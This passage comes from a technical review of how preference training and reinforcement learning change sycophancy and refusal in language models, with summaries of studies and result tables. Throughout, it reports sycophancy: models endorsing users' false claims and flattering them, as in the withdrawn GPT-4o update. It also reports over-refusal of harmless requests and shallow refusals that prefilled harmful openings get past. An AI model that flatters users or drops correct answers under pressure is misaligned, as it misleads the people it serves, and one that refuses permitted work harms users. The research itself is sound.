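Suppose the reference model endorses a false claim in 30% of its answers, and each of those answers earns one more unit of reward than a correction. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy endorses the claim 54% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$ it does so 76% of the time, and at $\beta=0.1$ it almost never corrects the user. A more accurate reference model gives some protection. If it endorses the claim in only 1% of its answers, the optimal policy does so 7% of the time at $\beta=0.5$, but still more than 99% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

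Any method that reaches this optimum has the same bias, however much compute it uses. Best-of-$N$ sampling produces a similar bias without any training. If every endorsing answer in the example scores higher than every correction, the best of four samples endorses the claim unless all four are corrections, so the probability of endorsement is again 76%.

Heavier optimization can turn a fall in agreement into a rise. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of the answers that agree with the user score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Corrections have the higher average, and training at $\beta=5$ lowers agreement from 30% to 28%. With heavier optimization, at $\beta=1$, the few answers that score 5 gain enough probability to raise agreement to 57%. A developer who checked only the average rewards would have expected agreement to fall.

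In preference training, the reward gap comes from the judges. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of one unit means judges choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. A much milder bias can do as much damage when $\beta$ is small. If judges choose that answer 55% of the time, the gap is only 0.2, but at $\beta=0.1$ that gap raises agreement from 30% to 76%. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some judges reward support for the user, while others share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

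To see how common such gaps are, they used factual questions that included a user's wrong suggestion or objection. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-$N$ sampling became more sycophantic as $N$ grew, and on the others it became less so. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT starting point. The overall effect of training depends on which questions users ask, since the reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts.

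One correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to keep agreement at its starting rate. In the example with a gap of one unit, the penalty is one unit. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the optimal policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

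### What a sycophancy score measures

Most tests count how often a model changes its answer under pressure. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out that this rate depends on both the strength of the user's influence and the model's initial confidence. They measure the two separately on multiple-choice questions. The model's lead is the log of the ratio of the probability it gives its own answer to the probability it gives the user's suggested answer. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead.

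For example, a model might give its own answer a probability of 60% and another answer 10%, a lead of 1.8. If the user's suggestion changes these to 40% and 30%, the lead falls to 0.3. This is a push of 1.5, but the model keeps its answer. A second model that starts at 40% and 20% has a lead of only 0.7, so the same push changes its answer. The second model would look more sycophantic in an ordinary test, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

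Yao and colleagues applied this method to 13 checkpoints from five families of models and found that the two forms of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. Models gave up their answers in conversation mainly after post-training. When the user only said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained model dropped correct answers more often than its pretrained version did, even when both were equally confident. If the objection also named another answer, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones.

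This makes the wording of an objection important, and it helps explain why studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions about DPO.

### The rise in OLMo 3

The best-documented increase during DPO is in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026). They studied OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The test used 1,000 factual questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly at first. The user then challenged the answer in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The score is the share of correct answers that became wrong.

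OLMo 3 gave in to the user 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO, and 33% after the reinforcement learning that followed. That last stage rewarded answers a program could check, so the result shows only that this kind of reinforcement learning barely changed the rate.

Nearly half of the DPO data came from delta learning. A strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer, and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer, so nobody had to compare individual pairs. Most of the remaining pairs came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers. Blank and colleagues trained separate models on each part. The rate was 21% with the GPT-judged pairs and 35% with the delta-learning pairs, or 38% according to an appendix table. When the researchers swapped the labels, making the weak model's answers the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

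The prompts, the answers and the loss were the same in the original and swapped runs, so the labels caused the difference. Swapping the labels is not a solution, however, because it taught the model to prefer worse answers. The model's score on the full exam the questions came from fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to name an option.

### Learning the difference between two teachers

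Blank and colleagues explain the result with DPO's implicit reward. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best accounts for the labels is

$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y)},$$

where the two probabilities are those that the teacher models give the answer. A habit earns a high reward if it is much more common in the strong teacher than in the weak one, even if it is rare in both. The researchers therefore predicted that the student's sycophancy would follow the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' own rates. They trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers, and this log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation ($R^2=0.76$). Some of the pairs were:

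| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Log-ratio of teachers' rates | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |

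Qwen3-14B gave in to only 5.3% of objections, but the student trained on its answers gave in to 36.5%. Llama-3.1-8B was far more sycophantic than Qwen3-14B but produced a less sycophantic student, because the model that wrote the rejected answers was sycophantic too. A developer who screened only the model that writes the chosen answers would have picked Qwen3-14B and ended up with the more sycophantic student.

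In most families the more sycophantic teacher is also larger and more capable, so the correlation might arise because the student responds to the gap in ability. The two OLMo 2 models help separate these explanations because the smaller one is more sycophantic. The student was more sycophantic when the smaller model wrote the chosen answers, as the log-ratio predicts, but the difference was only six points.

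More training also made the model give in more often. The rate was 14% with 10,000 delta-learning pairs (barely above the SFT model's rate), 27% with 50,000, and 33% with 100,000. The model's accuracy at ranking the preference pairs improved along a similar curve.

### Other losses and other data

The effect is not peculiar to DPO's loss, as the comparison of loss functions already showed. These are the rates for models trained from the same SFT checkpoint:

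| Training on the OLMo 3 preference data | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.5% |
| SFT on chosen answers | 21.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% |
| KTO | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 39.2% |
| IPO | 42.4% |
| ORPO | 44.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% |

APO-Zero and APO-Down are variants of DPO that control whether the chosen answer's probability goes up or down. The ranking among the losses is less reliable than the overall pattern, because the researchers used recommended settings instead of tuning each method. The APO-Down model gave no readable answer to about half of the objections, and the IPO model gave none to more than a quarter. The ORPO model did not have this problem, and its rate was still 44%.

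SFT and DPO are both cheap and converge reliably, so low cost can't explain the difference between them. The worst methods all contrast chosen answers with rejected ones, and all are offline. Blank and colleagues did not run PPO, GRPO or online DPO on these pairs, and those runs would be the most useful missing evidence on whether a more expensive method would have avoided the problem. If a reward model learned the same log-ratio, reinforcement learning should produce the same habit. But a separate reward model might miss such a faint signal, or a policy trained on its own answers might respond to it differently.

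DPO's effect on sycophancy depended on the preference data. Tülu 3's original data came from a varied pool of models, with GPT judging the answers, and DPO on those data lowered the sycophancy rate from 11% to 7%. When the researchers replaced the answers with delta-learning pairs from the two Qwen models, DPO raised the rate to 27%. The SFT model and the prompts were the same, so the choice of teachers caused the difference. Blank and colleagues suggest using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, which would keep DPO's low cost.

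DPO on delta-learning data made the models more responsive to bare disagreement, but not to challenges in which the user named a specific wrong answer. The models already gave in to most of those challenges after SFT. OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The Tülu 3 model gave in 71% of the time after SFT and 60% after DPO on delta-learning pairs.

### Searching the data for the cause

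Blank and colleagues found no small set of flattering examples that had caused the rise and could be removed to fix it. Only 4% of the examples were conversations of several turns, and the user corrected a fact in just 11. According to a judge model, chosen answers agreed with the user's view slightly less often (5.9%) than rejected ones (6.4%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time.

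This rules out the simplest version of the account by Shapira and colleagues, in which judges visibly prefer agreement. Their covariance condition can still hold, because a reward learned from these pairs can favor giving in to the user even if no pair shows it. But a developer who checked the pairs for flattery would have seen no reason to worry.

Automatic filters did little better. Blank and colleagues scored each pair by how closely the difference between its two answers matched the change DPO made to the model's internal activity. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

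In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried again in November with a different internal measure. Their judge model marked less than 1% of the answers as sycophantic, and again more of these were among the rejected answers. Using the measure to remove 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy slightly, but only because the model also lost some of what DPO taught, much as it did with a lower learning rate. The text that triggered the measure most strongly was mostly formatting and sentence boundaries, much like the text that triggered a random measure.

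Fel and colleagues had more success by changing the training objective. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and confirmed that shifting the activity along it changed how often the model gave in to the user. During DPO, they added a penalty whenever the margin between the chosen and rejected answers depended on that direction. The model could still represent agreement, but training could no longer use it to tell the two answers apart. With the best version of the penalty, sycophancy stayed near the SFT model's level while benchmark scores reached those of ordinary DPO. The method also worked on models of 13 and 32 billion parameters.

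A model can therefore gain from DPO without becoming more sycophantic, even with a stable offline method and unchanged data. To use the penalty, someone has to know which behavior to look for, find its direction and choose the penalty's strength. Several other versions of the penalty failed.

### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference training is blamed too much for sycophancy. The team tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and a smaller open model, SmolLM3, after every training stage. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer to a math or medical question when the user disputes it. The second measured agreement with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research. The third measured social sycophancy, such as validating a person who has behaved badly or avoiding direct advice. The scores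 below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Model and test | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, arguing back | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| OLMo 3, opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| OLMo 3, social | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3, arguing back | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Tülu 3, opinions | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
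| Tülu 3, social | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

For SmolLM3, preference training did not raise any of the three scores. Across all nine comparisons, it raised the score four times, by an average of 4.2 points. SFT raised social sycophancy much more, by between 27 and 35 points. The scores for the pretrained models are less certain because those models needed a different prompt format and often wrote incoherent answers, which the researchers left out.

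These results seem to contradict the doubling that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3. The kind of pressure probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to claims of expertise, reasons and citations. OLMo 3 already gave in to most of these after SFT, just as it gave in to nearly every challenge that named an answer, so DPO had less room to make it worse. For Tülu 3, DPO lowered the rate in both studies.

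On the opinion test, OLMo 3's score rose by 2.2 points during DPO and by another 11.7 during reinforcement learning, although the rewards in that later stage mostly concerned checkable answers. So reinforcement learning, the more expensive stage, was not the safer one on this measure, and a level score on bare objections did not predict agreement on opinions. Each stage uses different data as well as a different method, so none of these changes can be attributed to the algorithm alone.

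Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated a sycophancy direction in the models. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model were SFT datasets, and the SFT data were much larger in volume. Yang and colleagues caution that this measure does not establish cause. The experience with OLMo 3's preference data supports that caution, because a dataset can score low and still make a model more sycophantic.

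### The choice of rejected answer

The effect of DPO also depends on which fault the rejected answers illustrate. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) studied this in *Rolling With Resistance*, using motivational interviewing, a style of counseling for people with mixed feelings about changing a habit such as drinking. When a client argues against change, a counselor can fail by giving in and dropping the subject, or by lecturing. A good reply respects the client's view and keeps the subject open.

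The researchers trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on preference sets that shared the same kind of chosen answers. In one set the rejected answers gave in to the client, and in the other they confronted the client. A judge model then compared each trained model's replies with those of its starting model. On Qwen3-8B, where 50% would mean no change, the results were:

| Training | Keeps the goal in view | Respects the client |
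|---|---|---|
| DPO against giving in | 52% | 53% |
| DPO against both faults | 42% | 58% |
| DPO against confrontation | 40% | 61% |
| SFT on good replies | 35% | 52% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 45% | 81% |

Training against confrontation made the model softer and less persistent. Persistence fell in all three models, with every random seed. In one example, a client mentioned drinking five or six beers in an evening. The starting model noted that this could still be binge drinking, but the trained model replied "That's a good point" and dropped the concern. Training against giving in changed almost nothing, because the models already rarely gave in.

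The trade-off worsened when Chen and colleagues weakened the restraint by lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.05. The share of comparisons won on persistence fell from 40% to 26%, while the share won on respect rose from 61% to 73%. The algorithm and data were unchanged, so this is fairly direct evidence that more optimization can make a model more accommodating, although the run at 0.05 used a single seed.

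They also found that DPO training on scripted bad replies did not change the model's own replies, because it would not have written the scripted ones anyway. The model still learned to rank those pairs correctly about 80% of the time. Only rejected answers sampled from the model itself changed its behavior.

The softening resembles sycophancy, but Chen and colleagues do not claim they are the same. Human coders often disagreed about what counted as persistence, though their majority verdict matched the judge in 76% of the comparisons with a clear winner. Training by imitation (SFT) also reduced persistence in this setting.

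### Using the same methods to reduce sycophancy

If the reward and data largely determine the direction of change, the same method should be able to increase sycophancy in one run and reduce it in another. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 40 GRPO runs in which the reward either emphasized or suppressed a particular value, such as mentorship. Sycophancy ended above the neutral run's average in 19 of the 20 runs that emphasized a value, and below it in all 20 that suppressed one. Most of the differences were small, but every run used the same algorithm, so the consistent split must come from the reward.

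There is less evidence on which method best removes sycophancy. An individual's blog offers a small comparison, which is minor evidence because it covers one model and mostly single runs. The blogger made Qwen3-8B sycophantic with SFT, then tried to reverse this with 3,074 pairs of honest and sycophantic answers. *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model* covers IPO, and *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* adds GRPO, with a reward model trained on the same pairs.

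| Model | Correct answers dropped after an objection | Accuracy without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.9% | 61.6% |
| Made sycophantic | 60.0% | 48.5% |
| DPO | 26.4% | 57.7% |
| IPO | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| SimPO | 10.4% | 55.8% |
| GRPO | 8.2% | 53.1% |

GRPO did best on objections, but SimPO, which needs no new answers during training, did almost as well and lost less accuracy. Neither IPO nor GRPO was easy to use. The first GRPO run, at a learning rate taken from the literature, had no effect, and a version with a good-or-bad reward remained more sycophantic than the DPO model. The successful GRPO model also hedged in 18% of its answers, so some of its resistance to pressure came from not giving a definite answer.

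A method can also optimize its objective without fixing the behavior it targets. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with DPO on pairs meant to bring its endorsement of users' actions into line with human responses. The training statistics showed that the model was learning the preference, but its rate of endorsement on open-ended advice questions still missed the target.

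### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved reinforcement learning. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

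OpenAI describes its training as SFT followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how adding a signal could have such a large effect. Suppose the main reward takes one point off for flattery and user ratings add two. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, it raises the total by 0.2. For a model that starts out flattering in 30% of its answers, the optimal rate of flattery at $\beta=0.1$ goes from under 1% to 76%. Training could be stable in both cases. OpenAI mentions no collapse or instability in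 its account, and attributes the failure to the combination of signals. Shapira and colleagues would also expect user ratings to be among the most biased kinds of feedback, because the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer.

OpenAI's evaluations of the model's behavior generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small trial in which users seemed to like the new version, and released it. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to the reward, so a model that had learned to earn those ratings by pleasing people was likely to pass.

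## Refusals

Most safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model that has only learned to open with "I cannot" can score as well as one that avoids harmful content throughout its answer. The count also doesn't measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A training method can therefore score well on these tests and still produce refusals that are shallow or indiscriminate.

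### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training shallow if it changes the model's token probabilities mainly at the very start of the answer. This can happen because the probability of a whole answer is a product. For a harmful answer with tokens $h_1,\dots,h_n$,

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_2\mid x,h_1)\cdots\pi(h_n\mid x,h_{<n}).$$

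If training makes the first token of a harmful answer 1,000 times less likely, the whole answer becomes 1,000 times less likely, even if the probability of each later token, given the tokens before it, stays the same. The model then rarely starts a harmful answer, but if it does start one, it is as likely to finish it as before.

The opening words of an answer have a large effect on whether the rest is harmful. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had learned from pretraining alone how a text with that opening usually continues.

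To find out where in the answer safety training had acted, they gave the chat model and the pretrained model the same harmful answers and compared the two models' predictions for each next token. The difference at position $k$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pretrained}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\big).$$

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared Llama and Gemma chat models with their base models on harmful answers. In both families, the chat and base models' next-token predictions differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. When the start of a harmful answer was already written, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it in 42% to 57% of cases, although it almost never gave a harmful answer to the same requests normally.

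Qi and colleagues expect this weakness from both SFT and reinforcement learning. People who write SFT examples don't write answers that begin to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it produces almost no bad starts for the reward to penalize, so the usual advantage of training on its own answers disappears. DPO's rejected answers contain harmful tokens after the first few, but its loss depends on the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so a large enough fall in the probability of the first few can make the loss small.

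A model with shallow refusals still seems to detect harm later in its answer, but doesn't act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguished harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers went on. The difference was clearest at inserted tokens of the kind that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and much weaker in the answer text itself.

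### Deeper refusals from the same loss

Qi and colleagues used ordinary SFT to train Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. They wrote 256 examples in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and mixed them with ordinary instructions that the model itself had answered. The trained model continued a harmful answer in only 3% to 5% of cases. In two other kinds of adversarial test, the rate of harmful answers fell from 37–84% to 1–19%. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. So SFT, the cheapest method, can produce such refusals if the data include examples that nobody would write naturally.

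Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, did something similar with DPO, leaving its loss unchanged. They first had to clean the preference data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a popular safety dataset, 82% of the chosen answers were unsafe, because the labels only marked the safer of two answers. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 87% of the rejected answers were safe, because the labels reflected helpfulness. Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840. The two answers in these pairs differ clearly, whereas Razin and colleagues' DPO runs lowered refusal rates by training on pairs of near-identical refusals.

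They then sorted the pairs by difficulty. The untrained model answered each prompt, and a pair counted as easy if that answer was closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. The full method splits the sorted pairs into three stages. Within a stage, training draws from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. Between stages, the current policy becomes the new reference model.

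Kumar and colleagues measured depth by how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Averaged over tokens 20 to 100, the drop was 3.3 with ordinary DPO, which made a typical token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with the full method, which made it about 8,000 times less likely.

They also tested simpler versions. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks for versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that started without safety training.

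| Order of the pairs | Reference model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed | 23.5% |
| Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% |
| Growing pool | Fixed | 13.9% |
| Three stages, random within each | Updated | 19.1% |
| Three stages, growing pool within each | Updated | 9.9% |

Using the growing pool without changing the reference model produced most of the improvement. The pool changes the order of the data, but it also makes training sample the easy pairs more often. Kumar and colleagues measured depth only for ordinary DPO and the full method, so it is unclear how much of the extra depth comes from the order of the pairs.

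Some of it probably comes from heavier optimization. Each time the reference model changes, the policy can move away from a new starting point. If all three stages used the same reward and reached their optimum, the final policy would be proportional to $\pi_0\exp(3r/\beta)$, the result of a single stage with $\beta$ a third as large. The stages use different pairs, so this is only a rough guide. The side effects were small. Over-refusal stayed below 2% on XSTest, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, fell by one to three points.

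The difference would hardly have shown up in the usual training statistics. On held-out pairs, ordinary DPO ranked the safe answer higher 84% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, and the full method did so 85% to 90% of the time. Ordinary DPO was also inconsistent across random seeds. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B trained this way gave harmful answers 45.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points over three training runs.

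### Plain answers, reasoning and preference pairs

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of teaching pretrained models to refuse: SFT on plain answers, SFT on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests on two adversarial test sets, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and how often it refused XSTest's harmless prompts.

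| Model and training | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, pretrained | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
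| Gemma-2-9B, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest harmful compliance in all three models, but part of its lead may come from training on more safety examples. Both kinds of SFT used 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails and 16,000 ordinary instructions. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 BeaverTails prompts and no ordinary instructions. Training only on safety examples would also be expected to increase over-refusal, yet ORPO refused fewer harmless prompts than plain SFT, although on Gemma the difference is within the margin of error.

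Adding reasoning to the SFT data reduced over-refusal in every model and nearly eliminated it in Gemma. Harmful compliance also fell on StrongREJECT but changed little on WildJailbreak. The longer answers took more compute to generate, and the reasoning models did worse on other tasks. On a 200-question exam, Gemma scored roughly 54% after plain SFT, 46% after ORPO and 42% after SFT with reasoning.

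The over-refusal rates are approximate. Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miss refusals that are worded differently. When they ran the same ORPO model twice under matched conditions, it switched between refusing and complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

ORPO's strong result here is consistent with Janiak and colleagues' comparison. ORPO was safer than SFT in both studies, and that is the only comparison they share. Janiak and colleagues found ORPO the least safe of the preference methods, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test DPO, KTO or PPO.

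The researchers also examined where refusal happens inside the network. They swapped internal activity between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time, and measured the effect on refusal. In the Llama model trained with plain SFT, a single attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. Reasoning data shifted most of the effect to a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, while ORPO spread it thinly over several such layers. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread refusal evenly over many components. In Qwen, feed-forward layers had the largest effect under all three kinds of training.

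Gemma's SFT model complied with 44.2% of the WildJailbreak requests even though its refusal was spread widely, which might be expected to make refusal more robust. The effect of training on internal structure evidently depends on the base model. Nguyen and colleagues also computed the direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions for SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction for SFT with reasoning. By this measure, reasoning data changed the mechanism of refusal more than preference pairs did.

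### Keeping refusals during later training

A model also needs to keep refusing harmful requests after later training on unrelated tasks. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on math, engineering, law and cybersecurity questions with six methods, then tested their resistance to adversarial prompts. They report that the models were about equally safe after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but differed sharply after 200,000 or more. Models trained with SFT and DPO became less safe as training went on, and those trained with ORPO remained the safest.

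Averaged over all lengths of training, however, the differences are small. After math training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 6.8% of the adversarial requests under ORPO, 8.5% under SFT and 9.1% under DPO. After training on the other three subjects, the compliance rate was between 10.8% and 12.4% for every method, a spread well within the margin of error. Vennemeyer and colleagues say that adding a KL penalty slowed the loss of safety, but after math training that method had the highest average compliance rate, at 11.5%.

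ORPO's safety also came with lower accuracy on the new task. After 800,000 tokens of math training, the ORPO model complied with 8.7% of the adversarial requests and solved 60.0% of the math problems. Inoculation prompting is a variant of SFT that explicitly asks for unwanted behavior in some training prompts, so that the model associates the behavior with being asked for it. The model trained this way complied with 9.3% of the requests and solved 73.5% of the problems. ORPO may have kept its refusals partly because it learned less of the new task. Usefulness in this study means accuracy on the task, so the results don't show whether any method increased over-refusal.

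Qi and colleagues found a larger benefit from restraining mainly the first few tokens of an answer. They modified the SFT loss so that the probabilities of the first five tokens could hardly change, while later tokens remained almost free. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, ordinary SFT raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the modified loss, the rate was 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. On math, where ordinary SFT made the model only slightly more harmful, the restraint lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. This form of stability preserves refusals that depend on the first few tokens, but it doesn't extend the safety training to later tokens.

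### Reinforcement learning against SFT

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and those steps can also go wrong. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT for making such models safer. The reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE++, has no value network but keeps PPO's clipping and a KL penalty. A public reward model scored the answers. The table gives refusal rates on AIR-Bench, a set of harmful requests, and accuracy on AIME 2024 math problems.

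| Training | Refusals, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Math | Refusals, Qwen3-8B | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26% | 46.3% | 40% | 74.2% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 25% | 42.6% | 29% | 67.6% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 41% | 39.6% | 43% | 60.1% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59% | 46.9% | 51% | 74.7% |
| Preference training on R2D-R1 | 41% | 41.7% | 55% | 68.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 66% | 49.5% | 58% | 75.2% |

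Reinforcement learning beat the best SFT run by 7 points in both models and preserved math ability at least as well. The choice of SFT dataset made a much larger difference, with 34 points between the best and worst on the smaller model and 22 on the larger one, though the STAR-1 runs made five passes over the data and the others made only one. The source of the data may matter as well as its quality. STAR-1's answers come from DeepSeek-R1, and training on them raised a separate safety score by 0.39 for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite model, which started from a higher score.

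The seven-point lead isn't purely an effect of the algorithm, because SFT trained the model on DeepSeek-R1's answers, while reinforcement learning trained it on its own answers, as rated by a reward model. Jia and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal, so a model could have scored higher by refusing more requests of every kind.

### Over-refusal: data, algorithm and reward

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to harmless wording in harmful training prompts. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Training the model to refuse that request can teach it to refuse harmless requests that contain those phrases. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training prompt and keep the rest. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these harmless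 versions before safety training and 71.4% after SFT on a mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to be much less like the original prompts, the trained model refused 45.4% of them.

The proposed remedy is to train the model to answer the harmless versions. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 such examples. They tried both sets with SFT and with PPO, using a rule-based reward for PPO. The table averages their results over three sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones.

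| Training of the Llama 3 model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 83.4% | 6.5% |
| SFT, ordinary instructions | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| SFT, matched harmless prompts | 4.4% | 28.5% |
| PPO, ordinary instructions | 2.8% | 34.9% |
| PPO, matched harmless prompts | 13.3% | 16.2% |

With ordinary instructions, the SFT model refused 96% of grade-school math problems, while the PPO model refused none. SFT with matched prompts came close to PPO with ordinary instructions on both measures, so better data made up for most of the difference between the two methods. When both methods had matched prompts, PPO refused fewer harmless requests but answered three times as many harmful ones, so its result was not clearly better.

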